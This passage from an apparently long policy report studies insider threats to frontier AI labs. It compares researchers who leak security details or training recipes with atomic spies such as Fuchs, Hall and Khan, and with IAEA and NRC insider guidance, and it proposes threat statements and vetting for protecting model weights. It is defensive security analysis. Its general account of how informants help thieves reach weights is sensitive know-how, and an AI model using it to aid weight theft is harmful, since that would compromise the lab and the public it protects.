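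It makes sense for a company to keep its defences secret and to plan for the secrets getting out. In the five-stage example, the defences stop 97 percent of uninformed attacks and 87 percent of informed ones. A company that counts on the 97 percent is relying on everyone who knows the defences to keep quiet. If it decides that 87 percent is good enough, secrecy gives it a margin of ten percentage points in case attackers are stronger than it planned for.

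Secrecy also makes attackers less sure that they will succeed. According to *Security of Nuclear Information*, confidentiality makes an attack "more difficult or uncertain". Lafleur and colleagues noticed a similar effect in robberies, where even unarmed guards made the outcome less predictable, which encouraged thieves to bring weapons or plan for longer. An informant removes some of the uncertainty and might persuade a cautious attacker to go ahead.

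Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how strong the defences are. When the NRC revised its rule, several members of the public wanted it to plan for about 19 attackers, the number of terrorists on September 11, 2001. The commission disagreed, but would not publish the number it had chosen. The IAEA also warns against classifying too much information, because this costs money and leads people to take the labels less seriously.

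### What researchers know about the defences

Researchers usually know less about the defences than the infrastructure engineers who run the computers, storage and networks do. AI developers publish few details of what each employee can see, so the table gives reasonable guesses for a large laboratory. In a small company, the same person may do both jobs.

| Subject | Researcher | Infrastructure engineer |
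|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | The system she uses to run models | Often most of the places that hold copies |
| Who can reach them | Her own team, and the steps she follows to get access | How the system grants access, including exceptions |
| What sets off an alarm | A little, mainly from warnings she has received | More, though security staff know most |
| Unrepaired flaws | Those that get in the way of her work | Many of those in the systems she runs |
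| When a new model will be ready | Often exactly | Roughly, from the computing schedule |

By this comparison, a researcher might help a thief with one stage of the attack, while an engineer might help with three. In the five-stage example, the researcher's help would raise the chance of success from 3 percent to 5 percent, and the engineer's would raise it to 13 percent. The difference would be smaller at a company where researchers can browse the storage systems freely. It would be larger where most staff use the weights only through an interface that prevents copying, as RAND suggested in 2024. A researcher there could describe the interface but might not know which building the weights are in.

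However, some researchers know more about how the weights are guarded than their job titles suggest. A researcher who has spent months keeping a large training run going may know the storage system as well as the engineers do, because a long run regularly saves copies of the weights in case of a crash. She also learns what shortcuts her colleagues take when the official procedure is slow, and the people who wrote the procedure may not know about them.

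A researcher may help an attacker more by describing her colleagues than by describing the computers. The IAEA draft treats details of staff who have authorised access to nuclear material as sensitive information. In a robbery at the Paris jeweller Harry Winston, a security guard gave the thieves the names and addresses of employees, according to Sandia National Laboratories. An AI researcher who knows little about how the weights are stored could still tell a spy which engineer runs the storage, and whether he has money troubles or is unhappy at work.

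## What did atomic spies show about scientists as informants?

Two physicists at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave the Soviet Union a detailed account of the plutonium bomb in 1944 and 1945. They probably saved the Soviet programme between several months and two years. The programme still needed four years to build its copy, largely because it had to find uranium, build reactors and learn to make the parts. A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, helped Pakistan with the harder problem of producing bomb material, but he also went home and ran the work himself.

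### What Fuchs and Hall told the Soviet Union

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled the Nazis in 1933 and later joined Britain's atomic bomb project. According to Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs*, he went to New York in 1943 with a group of British scientists to study uranium enrichment, and moved to Los Alamos the next year. The Nuclear Museum says he specialised in implosion there and watched the first bomb test in July 1945. He passed his reports to Harry Gold, a courier for Soviet intelligence.

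An implosion bomb surrounds a ball of plutonium with explosives, shaped so that the blast squeezes it evenly until it is dense enough for a runaway chain reaction. A simpler design, the gun method, fires one piece of uranium into another. This method doesn't work with plutonium from a reactor, because some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons that start the chain reaction too early. The bomb then blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has reacted.

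Fuchs explained this problem to the Soviets. London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* prints his own list of what he handed over at one meeting near Los Alamos, including plutonium's high rate of spontaneous fission, much of what the laboratory knew about implosion, and the outer dimensions of the explosives. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, says the fission rate was completely new to Soviet physicists, who had no plutonium to test. Without this one-sentence warning, they might have planned a plutonium gun and learned that it would fail only after their first reactor was running. In June 1945 Fuchs also supplied a detailed description of the whole bomb.

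Theodore Hall joined Los Alamos at 18 as its youngest scientist. He worked on implosion experiments and told the Soviets about the implosion bomb and several ways of purifying plutonium, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Theodore Hall*. Smithsonian Magazine's *Spies who spilled atomic bomb secrets* says he passed on secrets before Fuchs did. Hall thought reports on the progress of experiments would be the most useful, because everyone already knew the principle of the bomb. He and Fuchs didn't know about each other, so the Soviets could put more trust in information that came from both.

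Both men largely fit the IAEA's definition of a passive insider, since they supplied information but did not take any plutonium. But Spartacus Educational's *Theodore Hall* says Hall handed over a large number of documents, so he may have taken or copied papers as well as sharing what he knew.

### Motives and detection

Neither man spied mainly for money. Retrospect Journal's *I Never Saw Myself as a Spy* (2024) explains that Fuchs did not want one country to become too powerful and could not understand why the West refused to share the bomb with an ally. He still felt some guilt, and in his 1950 confession he called passing on the plutonium bomb's design "the worst I have done".

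Hall approached the Soviets himself, so training scientists to be wary of strangers would not have stopped him. According to Bunk, he travelled to New York in October 1944, supposedly to celebrate his 19th birthday with his family, and he and his friend Saville Sax looked for a Soviet agent. The agents they found were sceptical until Hall showed them convincing information. He hoped that a Soviet bomb would deter the United States from using its own. Gusterson (2023) adds that Hall had heard that General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb programme, had named the Soviet Union as the weapon's real target.

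American codebreakers identified Fuchs and Hall in 1949 from Soviet cables sent during the war. By then Fuchs had been spying for at least five years, and the Soviet Union was about to test its bomb or had just done so. Fuchs confessed and received a 14-year prison sentence. The U.S. government never prosecuted Hall. It could not use the cables in court without revealing that it had broken the code, according to the Washington Examiner's *Outed from the Cold*. Hall was 70 when the government released files that named him, The Moscow Times' *U.S. Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration* reported.

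Another spy, Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden for longer. He passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946, but historians did not publicly identify him until 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). There could be others nobody has found.

### Secrecy at Los Alamos

Groves relied on compartmentalization, the rule that people should learn only what their jobs required. Thousands of workers at the uranium plants did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Los Alamos was more open internally. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves that the scientists had to discuss one another's problems, and they met weekly to do so.

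A stricter rule would not have kept implosion from Fuchs, because implosion was his job, but he could not know everything. According to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Britain tried to copy the American design when it began its own bomb project in 1947. More than twenty British scientists who had worked in different parts of Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs helped a lot, since he remembered more than the others and had also taken papers with him. Yet none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium without dissolving or reacting with it. If twenty insiders working openly together left gaps, one spy would have left more. The division of labour probably caused these gaps as much as the secrecy rules did.

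Secrecy also revealed information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret nuclear project, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too.

### How much time did the spies save?

Holloway believes the stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union "months or even years", according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). He told the Nuclear Museum that Soviet physicists were good enough to build a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. In Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017), Flerov says the secrets saved one or two years at most, because the Soviet Union still had to make the explosives, the reactors and the plutonium. Flerov had worked on the Soviet bomb project, so he had some reason to play down the spies' contribution.

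Others rate the spies more highly. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, calls their information "quite significant" because the Soviets received so much of it and used it. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, wrote to a party official that espionage had provided very important guidelines for research. But neither the amount of information nor Kurchatov's praise shows how many months the spies saved.

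The Soviet bomb's early arrival is not good evidence of the spies' value either. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet test, which came almost four years before that. Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that American forecasters had mainly underestimated how far Stalin could force a ruined economy to serve one project. The bomb was late by the Soviets' own schedule, since Kurchatov had first promised one by 1947.

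The spies saved the Soviet Union less time than they could have because Soviet officials distrusted their information. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but Stalin did not order a research project until September 1942, partly because of the German invasion and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the British of planting the report. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, the chief bomb designer, Yulii Khariton, and his colleagues later checked everything in Fuchs's description because they could not be sure it was reliable.

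Kurchatov also had to hide where the information came from, so he kept much of it to himself. His scientists credited him with remarkable intuition, and many of them unknowingly repeated work that Los Alamos had already done. Soviet compartmentalization therefore reduced the value of the stolen secrets.

An informant's accurate report can also mislead, as happened with the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon than the atomic bomb. In 1948 Fuchs described the design that Los Alamos had discussed two years earlier. Soviet leaders gave his report to one group of physicists but not to another, which included Andrei Sakharov. The second group checked the first group's design and found that it would not work. Sakharov then proposed a different one, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in 1953. Fuchs had accurately reported what the Americans believed, but they were wrong and later dropped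 the design too.

### Did uranium set the pace?

The Soviet Union was very short of uranium when the war ended. Mellor (2021) reports in *Soviet uranium boosters* that the secret police counted only 430 tons of ore in spring 1945, and Gordin notes that Groves controlled 97 percent of the world's known supply. Most early Soviet uranium came from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium.

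In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov reckoned that the find brought forward the first experimental reactor by a year, which is about as long as the lower estimates of the time saved by all the spying. The bomb itself may not have come a year earlier as a result.

If a country designs a bomb and produces the material for it at the same time, the total time is that of the slower task:

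T = max(D, M)

Here D is the time the design takes and M is the time the material takes. Suppose the material takes 48 months, and the design would take 54 months without spies but only 36 with them. The spies cut 18 months from the design work, but the bomb is ready only six months sooner. If the design would have taken 40 months without spies, the bomb is ready no sooner with them.

The dates suggest that producing the plutonium took the Soviets longer than getting a design. They had Fuchs's description of a working design in June 1945. Their first experimental reactor started in December 1946, but they had no reactor large enough to make plutonium for a bomb until June 1948, three years after Fuchs's description. They tested the bomb 14 months later, in August 1949.

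Uranium ore explains only part of this delay, because the Soviets also had to build factories to purify the uranium, make very pure graphite for the reactors and extract the plutonium. The design work was also still unfinished in 1948, when Khariton's laboratory brought in an experienced engineer to help turn the design into a bomb. Producing material therefore probably set the pace, but we can't conclude that uranium supply alone did, or that design knowledge made no difference.

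### Knowledge that documents leave out

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing an atomic bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compare such knowledge to the skill of riding a bicycle, which nobody learns from a list of instructions. If they are right, someone who receives even a complete set of stolen documents still has a lot to learn.

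MacKenzie and Spinardi first cite Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to go there because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but the laboratory grew to several thousand staff, many of them solving engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that computer programs could not replace the judgment they had acquired from years of building and testing bombs.

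Their third source of evidence is how long other countries took.

| Country | Programme began | First test | Years | American design to copy? | Los Alamos bomb designers on the team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No |

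The Soviet and British teams both took longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. Khariton said that the information from Fuchs did not substantially reduce the experimental work. When he first requested 70 people, an official asked why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. The British planned for fewer than 400 staff in their whole atomic research establishment and had over 5,000 by 1952. The British team could not cast the explosives in exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape.

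As MacKenzie acknowledges, the totals in these comparisons do not show how long the design took, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. The countries also differed in money and urgency. France had no design to copy and took as long as Britain, but it started later, when more information was public.

The Livermore laboratory, which the United States set up in 1952, could use the country's existing stock of nuclear material and read the Los Alamos documents. Its first three tests still failed or disappointed, and it did not have a success until 1955. However, its scientists had deliberately chosen new designs instead of copying Los Alamos, so their failures do not show that copying would have been hard.

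Other evidence counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi. The first tests by the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all worked, which would be surprising if the crucial skills passed only from person to person. Three of these four countries also went from atomic to hydrogen bombs faster than the United States had. The weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed also had a motive to stress the importance of experience, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests.

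In the 1960s, the Livermore laboratory tested whether three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could design a bomb using only unclassified sources, according to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*. They produced a credible design, but they did not have to make anything. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and experienced bomb designers calculated the result. The experiment therefore shows that capable people can work out a design for themselves, but not how hard it would be to build.

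Iraq's programme suggests that building an atomic bomb is hard even with modern equipment. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and computer programs from abroad from the mid-1970s, but it still had no bomb in 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled staff, though an Israeli air raid on Iraq's reactor in 1981 also delayed the work.

### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole knowledge of how to make the material for a bomb. In May 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, a British, German and Dutch company that enriched uranium. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). Urenco used centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly lighter atoms needed for a bomb begin to separate from the rest.

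Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo* reports that a secret Dutch inquiry concluded in 1979 that Khan had been able to copy the firm's most advanced centrifuge technology between 1972 and 1975. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch campaign group, says that experts had already assumed he stole three other models. He also learned which companies could supply the parts, which let Pakistan buy components it could not yet make. The US Embassy in The Hague's *The Khan Affair* (1980) mentions the export of 6,500 specially hardened tubes from the Netherlands, described in the Dutch government's report on the case.

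Khan went far beyond a passive role. He returned to Pakistan in late 1975 with three years of experience with the people who made the centrifuges, which Fuchs could not give the Soviets through a courier. Khan took charge of Pakistan's enrichment work and built a network of suppliers and middlemen. In 2004 he confessed to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran.

Even so, Pakistan needed years to turn this knowledge into uranium suitable for bombs. By most accounts it was producing such uranium by the mid-1980s, about ten years after Khan left the Netherlands. American officials said that China had also given Pakistan a tested bomb design, but Pakistani engineers took several years to master it.

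The designs stayed useful for decades. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* reported in 2004 that Libya's first centrifuges resembled Urenco's earliest model. Starting in 2000, Libya had also ordered parts for 10,000 more centrifuges based on Urenco's second-generation model.

Gordin compares predicting the Soviet bomb with predicting artificial general intelligence today, when companies rather than armies keep the secrets. His comparison is about forecasting and works less well for stolen knowledge. A centrifuge design from the 1970s could still enrich uranium thirty years later, while a better training method may replace a stolen one within months. The Soviet Union also had to build an industry before it could use what Fuchs told it, but a rival AI laboratory may be able to use a stolen method at once.

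## Does nuclear guidance on passive insiders fit AI labs?

Nuclear guidance on passive insiders is a much better fit for a researcher who tells thieves how a company guards its weights than for one who gives away a training recipe. The IAEA wrote its guide to prevent the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of plants. Thieves who learn how the weights are guarded must still steal them, but a recipe is stolen once the listener understands it. A closer nuclear parallel for recipes is the secrecy around weapon designs, which is a separate tradition from the protection of plants.

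### Advice that carries over

The IAEA divides measures against insiders into preventive measures, which keep untrustworthy people out and limit what everyone else can do, and protective measures, which detect, delay and respond to an act that has already begun. AI companies can borrow the preventive measures more easily, because these work before anyone has disclosed anything.

The IAEA combines the need-to-know rule with a record of who looked at sensitive information and when. It wants especially strong protection for information about security weaknesses. An AI company could apply the same rules to a description of its storage systems or its latest training run.

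The IAEA also recommends dividing areas, duties, time and information so that no single insider is likely to have enough access, authority or knowledge to carry out a malicious act. An employee may enter only the rooms she needs, and only during her shift. The operator splits sensitive information into pieces and controls each one separately. An AI company could have one team choose the training data, another design the model's architecture and a third run the reinforcement learning, without any team seeing the others' methods.

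However, dividing information protects model weights better than it protects a training recipe. If a thief needs four facts to reach the weights and his informant knows only one, he still can't reach them. But part of a recipe can be useful without the rest. Suppose a recipe has ten independent techniques, each with a compute multiplier of 1.1. The whole recipe then has a multiplier of about 2.6, and an informant who knows only three of the techniques still gives away a multiplier of about 1.3.

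Trustworthiness checks on staff also carry over to AI labs. The IAEA recommends them before hiring and again during employment, with more thorough checks for people with more access. It would examine a network administrator more closely than someone in human resources. The checks look for debts, grievances, addictions and anything else that might lead a person to betray the operator or give in to blackmail.

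Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes a similar scheme for AI companies. Most employees would need only basic screening. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also answer questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who could move the weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. The level of screening depends mainly on what people can do with a model. A researcher who knows the whole training recipe but cannot copy the weights might get only a moderate check, so a company that worries about its recipe leaking should also screen people according to what they know.

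Trust checks on nuclear personnel have a mixed record. *NC3 Insider Threats* (Schouten 2019), a paper on the systems that control nuclear weapons, describes a study of an American submarine base with 1,700 nuclear weapons. The military had certified about 1,000 of the 5,000 service members there as reliable. Within a year, certified people were responsible for a suicide, a murder-suicide and two other murders. Those four failures are few among 1,000 people and involved violence rather than leaks, but a single informant can do a lot of damage.

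Spies' motives have also changed over time, which makes them harder to screen for. Schouten cites a US Defense Department study in which 74 percent of spies from the 1980s acted for money alone. Between 1990 and 2007 the share was 7 percent, and 57 percent acted out of divided loyalties. A check of bank accounts would have missed many of the later spies. The study also found that a third of spies began spying within six to eight months after an important event in their lives, which supports the IAEA's advice to repeat the checks.

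AI companies can also plan, as nuclear operators do, for attackers who have inside help. For example, a company could fully describe its defences to the friendly hackers who test them. If the hackers still can't copy the weights, a real thief would probably gain little from an informant who gave him the same description.

### When the conversation is the theft

The IAEA's protective measures need time to work. A plant detects an intruder, delays him and sends guards, and if he gets away with nuclear material, the authorities try to recover it. The agency says the response to a passive insider should depend on when the operator finds out about her, which could be as she obtains the information, as she passes it on or at the end of an investigation.

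If a researcher has described the defences, the company can still benefit from discovering the leak afterwards. Suppose thieves need six months to prepare after talking to her, and the company has a 10 percent chance of discovering the leak each month. It then has a 47 percent chance of finding out in time to change the defences. To keep a training recipe secret, however, the company has to stop her before she talks. It may still limit the damage afterwards, because the recipient needs time to train a model and a court might order a domestic competitor not to use the recipe. A foreign state would probably ignore such an order.

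A company can plan its security as if attackers know its guards' routines, because the guards may still stop them. Planning as if rivals know its training recipe doesn't help, because the recipe is the secret it is trying to protect. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the recipe must stay secret like a key, but unlike a key, it can't be replaced after a leak.

Nuclear operators can also measure how much material they have. If a store starts the month with 500 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 60, it should have 480 left. If staff find only 478, either two kilograms are missing or a measurement is wrong. Radiation detectors at the exits may also catch a thief. Neither check would reveal that an employee had given away a training recipe, because the recipe sets off no detector and the company still has all of it afterwards.

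Stocktaking would not reveal a theft of weights either, because a thief copies the file and leaves the original in place. But the company can measure and limit how much data goes out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest of RAND's five security levels, proposes a physical limit on the outgoing connection from the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were one gigabyte a day, sending out a one-terabyte model would take 1,000 days, while sending out a five-kilobyte recipe would take less than half a second.

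The IAEA wants operators to catch insiders who steal a little nuclear material at a time before they have collected a dangerous amount. A thief who takes 100 grams of plutonium at a time needs 80 thefts to collect eight kilograms, which international inspectors treat as roughly enough for a bomb. If each theft carries a 5 percent risk of detection, the chance that he completes all 80 undetected is under 2 percent. A researcher who reveals one technique a month doesn't need to reach a minimum amount, because the first technique is already useful.

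The IAEA expects a passive insider to stop if investigators are likely to identify her. Whether this deters her depends on how likely she thinks she is to be caught. Suppose someone offers a researcher $1 million, and she considers being caught as bad as losing $10 million. If money is all she cares about, she should refuse when she thinks the risk is above 10 percent. If she describes the lab's defences, a later break-in will probably prompt an investigation, and access records may show that only a dozen people had read the document describing them. If she discloses a training recipe, there may be no break-in to investigate. Hundreds of colleagues may know the same technique, and the recipient can say it discovered it independently, so she could reasonably think the risk is well below 10 percent.

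Suspicious behaviour is also harder to recognise in an AI lab than in a power plant. The IAEA recommends written procedures for recurring tasks, partly because colleagues can then notice when somebody departs from them. It also treats trying to get information outside one's job as a possible sign that someone is preparing a crime. But AI researchers are supposed to try new things and be curious about one another's results. One who asks how another team fixed its training run is much more likely to have the same problem than to be spying. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas, which makes it hard to confine each person to one.

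### Plant protection and weapons secrets

A defender of the IAEA guide could reply that paragraph 3.3 lists sensitive information, along with nuclear and other radioactive material, among the things an insider might steal. Someone who hands over such information has arguably stolen it, and so is more than a passive helper.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't help an AI company much. The IAEA sorts nuclear material into three categories by how attractive it is and what a bomb made from it could do, but the guide has no similar scale for information. The guide mainly covers protecting material and plants, and the information it discusses is mostly about those plants. Many of its protective measures, such as searches at exits and seals that show tampering, do little against someone who only talks.

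Nuclear security involves protecting secrets as well as plants. Schouten writes that security at nuclear facilities has traditionally focused on "guns, gates, and guards". Governments have also tried since the 1940s to keep nuclear weapon designs secret, mainly by classifying them and hunting for spies. The two traditions overlap, since weapons laboratories have fences and power plants have secret documents, but they treat informants differently.

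| | Protection of plants and material | Classification of weapon designs |
|---|---|---|
| What defenders protect | Nuclear material and equipment | Knowledge |
| What they try to prevent | Theft and sabotage | Disclosure to anyone without permission to know |
| Main methods | Barriers, alarms, guards and stocktaking | Background checks, need-to-know rules, closed buildings and counter-intelligence |
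| Role of an informant | Helps the attackers | Commits the main offence |
| Usual signs of failure | An alarm or missing material | A defector, an intercepted message or a rival's unexpected progress |
| What defenders can do afterwards | Stop the thief or recover the material | Prevent further leaks |

American law has separate rules for protecting nuclear sites and protecting secrets. The requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations that set out the design basis threats for nuclear plants and material do not replace the government's procedures for protecting classified material, so an operator may have to follow both. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret as soon as it exists, even if no official has marked it as such. A person who passes it on to help another country can go to prison for life, even if no one ever uses it to build a weapon.

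People who work on AI security already borrow from this tradition. Thiergart and colleagues base their requirements for buildings on the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle secrets. The walls must keep people outside from overhearing conversations, windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, and nobody may use wireless devices. The rules a company needs would depend on whether it wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithmic secrets. Soundproof walls make sense for secrets that people discuss aloud, but would do little to protect a file of weights.

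Others make the comparison more broadly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says AI companies face threats like those facing defence contractors, and suggests that something like a government security clearance would help AI companies divide up sensitive work. Arnold's *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) argues that Chinese intelligence services are very likely targeting American AI laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* concludes that a government-run project to build AI would need to draw on decades of counterespionage experience.

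The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted also split along the lines of the two traditions. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or worth the money. Most of those with an intelligence background thought such measures were essential for defending against foreign states.

AI companies would struggle to copy a weapons laboratory completely. A weapons designer has few other places to work, while an AI researcher can legally take years of experience to a competitor. The United States normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens, but Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of the leading AI researchers in the country in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Companies also have less power than governments to investigate people. California, where most of the leading AI companies have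 their headquarters, lets job applicants request a copy of certain background reports that employers commission. A specialist in economic espionage told the Senate that this can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because they should not show a candidate a counter-intelligence assessment.

Classification can also fail, as the spies at Los Alamos showed. But officials there saw the bomb's design as worth protecting for its own sake, and an AI company should see a valuable training recipe the same way.

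### Three ways to repair the category

One way to make the nuclear categories fit AI companies is to treat disclosing an algorithmic secret as active theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues come close to this by counting an insider who passes a secret to an unauthorised person as acting without authorisation, even if she was entitled to know it. The Economic Espionage Act, the American law against stealing trade secrets for a foreign government, covers people who communicate a secret as well as those who copy it.

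Export law offers another parallel. According to Just Security, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States legally counts as an export to that person's own country. The rule would not stop a researcher from briefing an American competitor, because it covers only controlled technology and foreign citizens, but it shows that a law can regulate the transfer of knowledge itself.

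Calling disclosure active theft would make clear how serious it is. Klaus Fuchs, for example, would count as a thief rather than a thief's helper. However, a company that used this label might rely on the wrong defences. Against active insiders, the IAEA recommends having two qualified people watch each other while they work, and it expects a non-violent insider to give up when confronted. But a colleague who watches a researcher at the office can't stop her from explaining a technique over dinner.

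Another fix is to reserve "passive" for people who reveal information about security architecture. This keeps the word's original meaning, and the IAEA's advice on responding to a passive insider would make sense unchanged. But the same researcher could describe both the defences and the training recipe, so a company would have to label each disclosure instead of the person. Disclosing recipes would also have no category unless the company counted it as theft.

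A company or regulator could instead write separate threat statements for secrets and weights. There is a precedent in nuclear law, where the Code of Federal Regulations has one design basis threat for sabotage and another for the theft of material. Those two describe almost identical attackers, but the statements for an AI company would differ a great deal. The table shows what they might contain.

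| | Threat statement for weights | Threat statement for secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Anyone who could run or sell a stolen model, including criminals | Mainly states and companies that train models |
| Inside help | An employee describes the defences or helps to copy the file | An employee discloses the secret |
| When the defence has failed | When a usable copy leaves the company's control | When an outsider learns an important technique |
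| Time to respond | Until the thief finishes copying the file | Until the employee talks |
| How to test the defences | Mock attacks by people who know the defences | Staged approaches by friendly questioners, and checks on who can see what |

RAND already uses separate scales of protection for weights and secrets, although it measures both against the same five levels of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that the 2024 report could list protections for each place a company uses its weights, such as training, research and public services. They could not do the same for secrets, which are found on laptops, in messages and in people's heads, so they organised their measures by how an attacker might obtain them. Romeo Dean's security forecast for *AI 2027* also set different tests for weights and secrets.

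Separate threat statements are the most useful of the three repairs, because they change what a company prepares for as well as what it calls the informant. A company can also combine them with the other two repairs, by counting disclosure as a completed theft in the statement for secrets and keeping the IAEA's definition of a passive insider in the statement for weights.

The main risk is that a company treats the two threats as unrelated. A spy who recruits a researcher may ask about both training methods and security, so someone has to read both threat statements and check how the same informant could contribute to each threat.

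### Where RAND's scale puts informants

RAND places insiders at the third of its five levels of attacker, which is reasonable for planning a budget but can mislead a company about informants. A company that reaches the third level of protection might believe it can cope with any insider, including one who works for a foreign intelligence agency.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do allow for such people elsewhere in their study. Their descriptions of the fourth and fifth levels of attacker include specialists in gathering secrets from people. At the fourth level of protection, strict compartments should limit an agent planted in the company by a foreign state to one area of research. The fifth level adds government-style clearances for people who handle certain secrets.

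The Code of Federal Regulations is clearer on this point because its description of the outside attackers includes the possibility that they may have an inside helper. RAND's scale could also list the inside help each attacker is likely to have. The entries in this table are suggestions and do not come from RAND.

| Level of attacker | Inside help to plan for |
|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | A careless remark, or a former employee who likes to talk |
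| OC2, individual professional | An employee who answers questions without realising why somebody is asking |
| OC3, criminal syndicate or industrial spy | One employee who sells information, or who acts alone |
| OC4, foreign intelligence agency | A researcher whom the agency has recruited or planted |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | Several informants in different teams, over many years |

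The last row is the most demanding. A state with informants in several teams can combine information that the company has kept separate. The IAEA admits that operators find it hard to plan for insiders who work together, because there are so many possible combinations. With 1,000 employees, there are 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The agency suggests instead checking whether measures that hinder cooperation, such as compartmentalization and surveillance, work well.

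### A design basis threat for AI companies

No regulator appears to have published a design basis threat for AI developers. The closest thing is the threat model that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 as part of their draft standard. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach RAND's highest security level within six months of deciding to. The contributors they thank include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI.

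Like a design basis threat, the draft describes the attackers and what they want. It adopts RAND's fifth and highest level of attacker. Its main case is a company close to automating its own AI research. The assets to protect include the most capable models, as well as research and software that could help an adversary build comparable ones. Thiergart and colleagues therefore treat algorithmic secrets as targets in their own right, as paragraph 3.3 of the IAEA guide would allow.

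The threat model is less specific about informants. It lists insiders as one route of attack, alongside hacking, break-ins and compromised suppliers, but doesn't separate insiders who only pass on information from those who take part in an attack. The draft's five grades of background check depend on a person's access to the protected models and critical infrastructure. As with the scheme that Just Security proposes, a researcher who knows the training methods but rarely touches the weights could end up in too low a grade. The network layout also puts the tightest controls around the weights, which sit in small enclaves, while most research takes place in a wider network with looser rules. That network has no connection to the outside world, but the people who use it can still pass on what they remember.

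The draft SL5 standard also has no regulator to enforce it, so AI companies can ignore it, whereas a nuclear operator must meet its design basis threat. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American systems for enforcing security rules, including the one for nuclear plants, and outlined lessons for AI. In their strictest option, Congress would create an institute in the Commerce Department to set security standards for developers of high-risk AI, with protection against foreign states as one of the goals. The institute could inspect companies, send its own hackers to test them and suspend operations that fell short.

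Mitch and colleagues expect this option to give the most security and to cost the industry the most. A voluntary certificate run by the companies themselves would be cheaper but would probably have weaker rules. Whoever ran the system could test the protection of weights more easily than the protection of secrets. Government hackers can try to copy the weights and report whether they succeeded. To test whether researchers give away secrets, the institute would have to send people to befriend them under false pretences, which staff might resent. The IAEA acknowledges that preventive measures are difficult to evaluate quantitatively.

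A regulator would also have to decide which attackers a company must defeat by itself and which the state should help it defeat, as states do in nuclear security. Thiergart and colleagues call their background checks the best approximation of a government clearance that a private company can manage, but leave open whether they are enough against the most capable states. According to Just Security, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing American AI companies on securing their most advanced models, and listed help with vetting staff as one option.

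## What can limit what one researcher gives away, and at what cost?

A company can best limit a leak by letting each researcher know only a few of its secrets. It can also make researchers harder to recruit as informants and leaks easier to trace, but it can't erase what researchers remember. Sharing research only with the teams that need it has few drawbacks and provides much of the benefit. Stricter measures slow research and intrude on private life, and experts disagree about whether they are worth it. Anthropic's published security commitments and California's law deal mainly with model weights.

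### Giving each person less to tell

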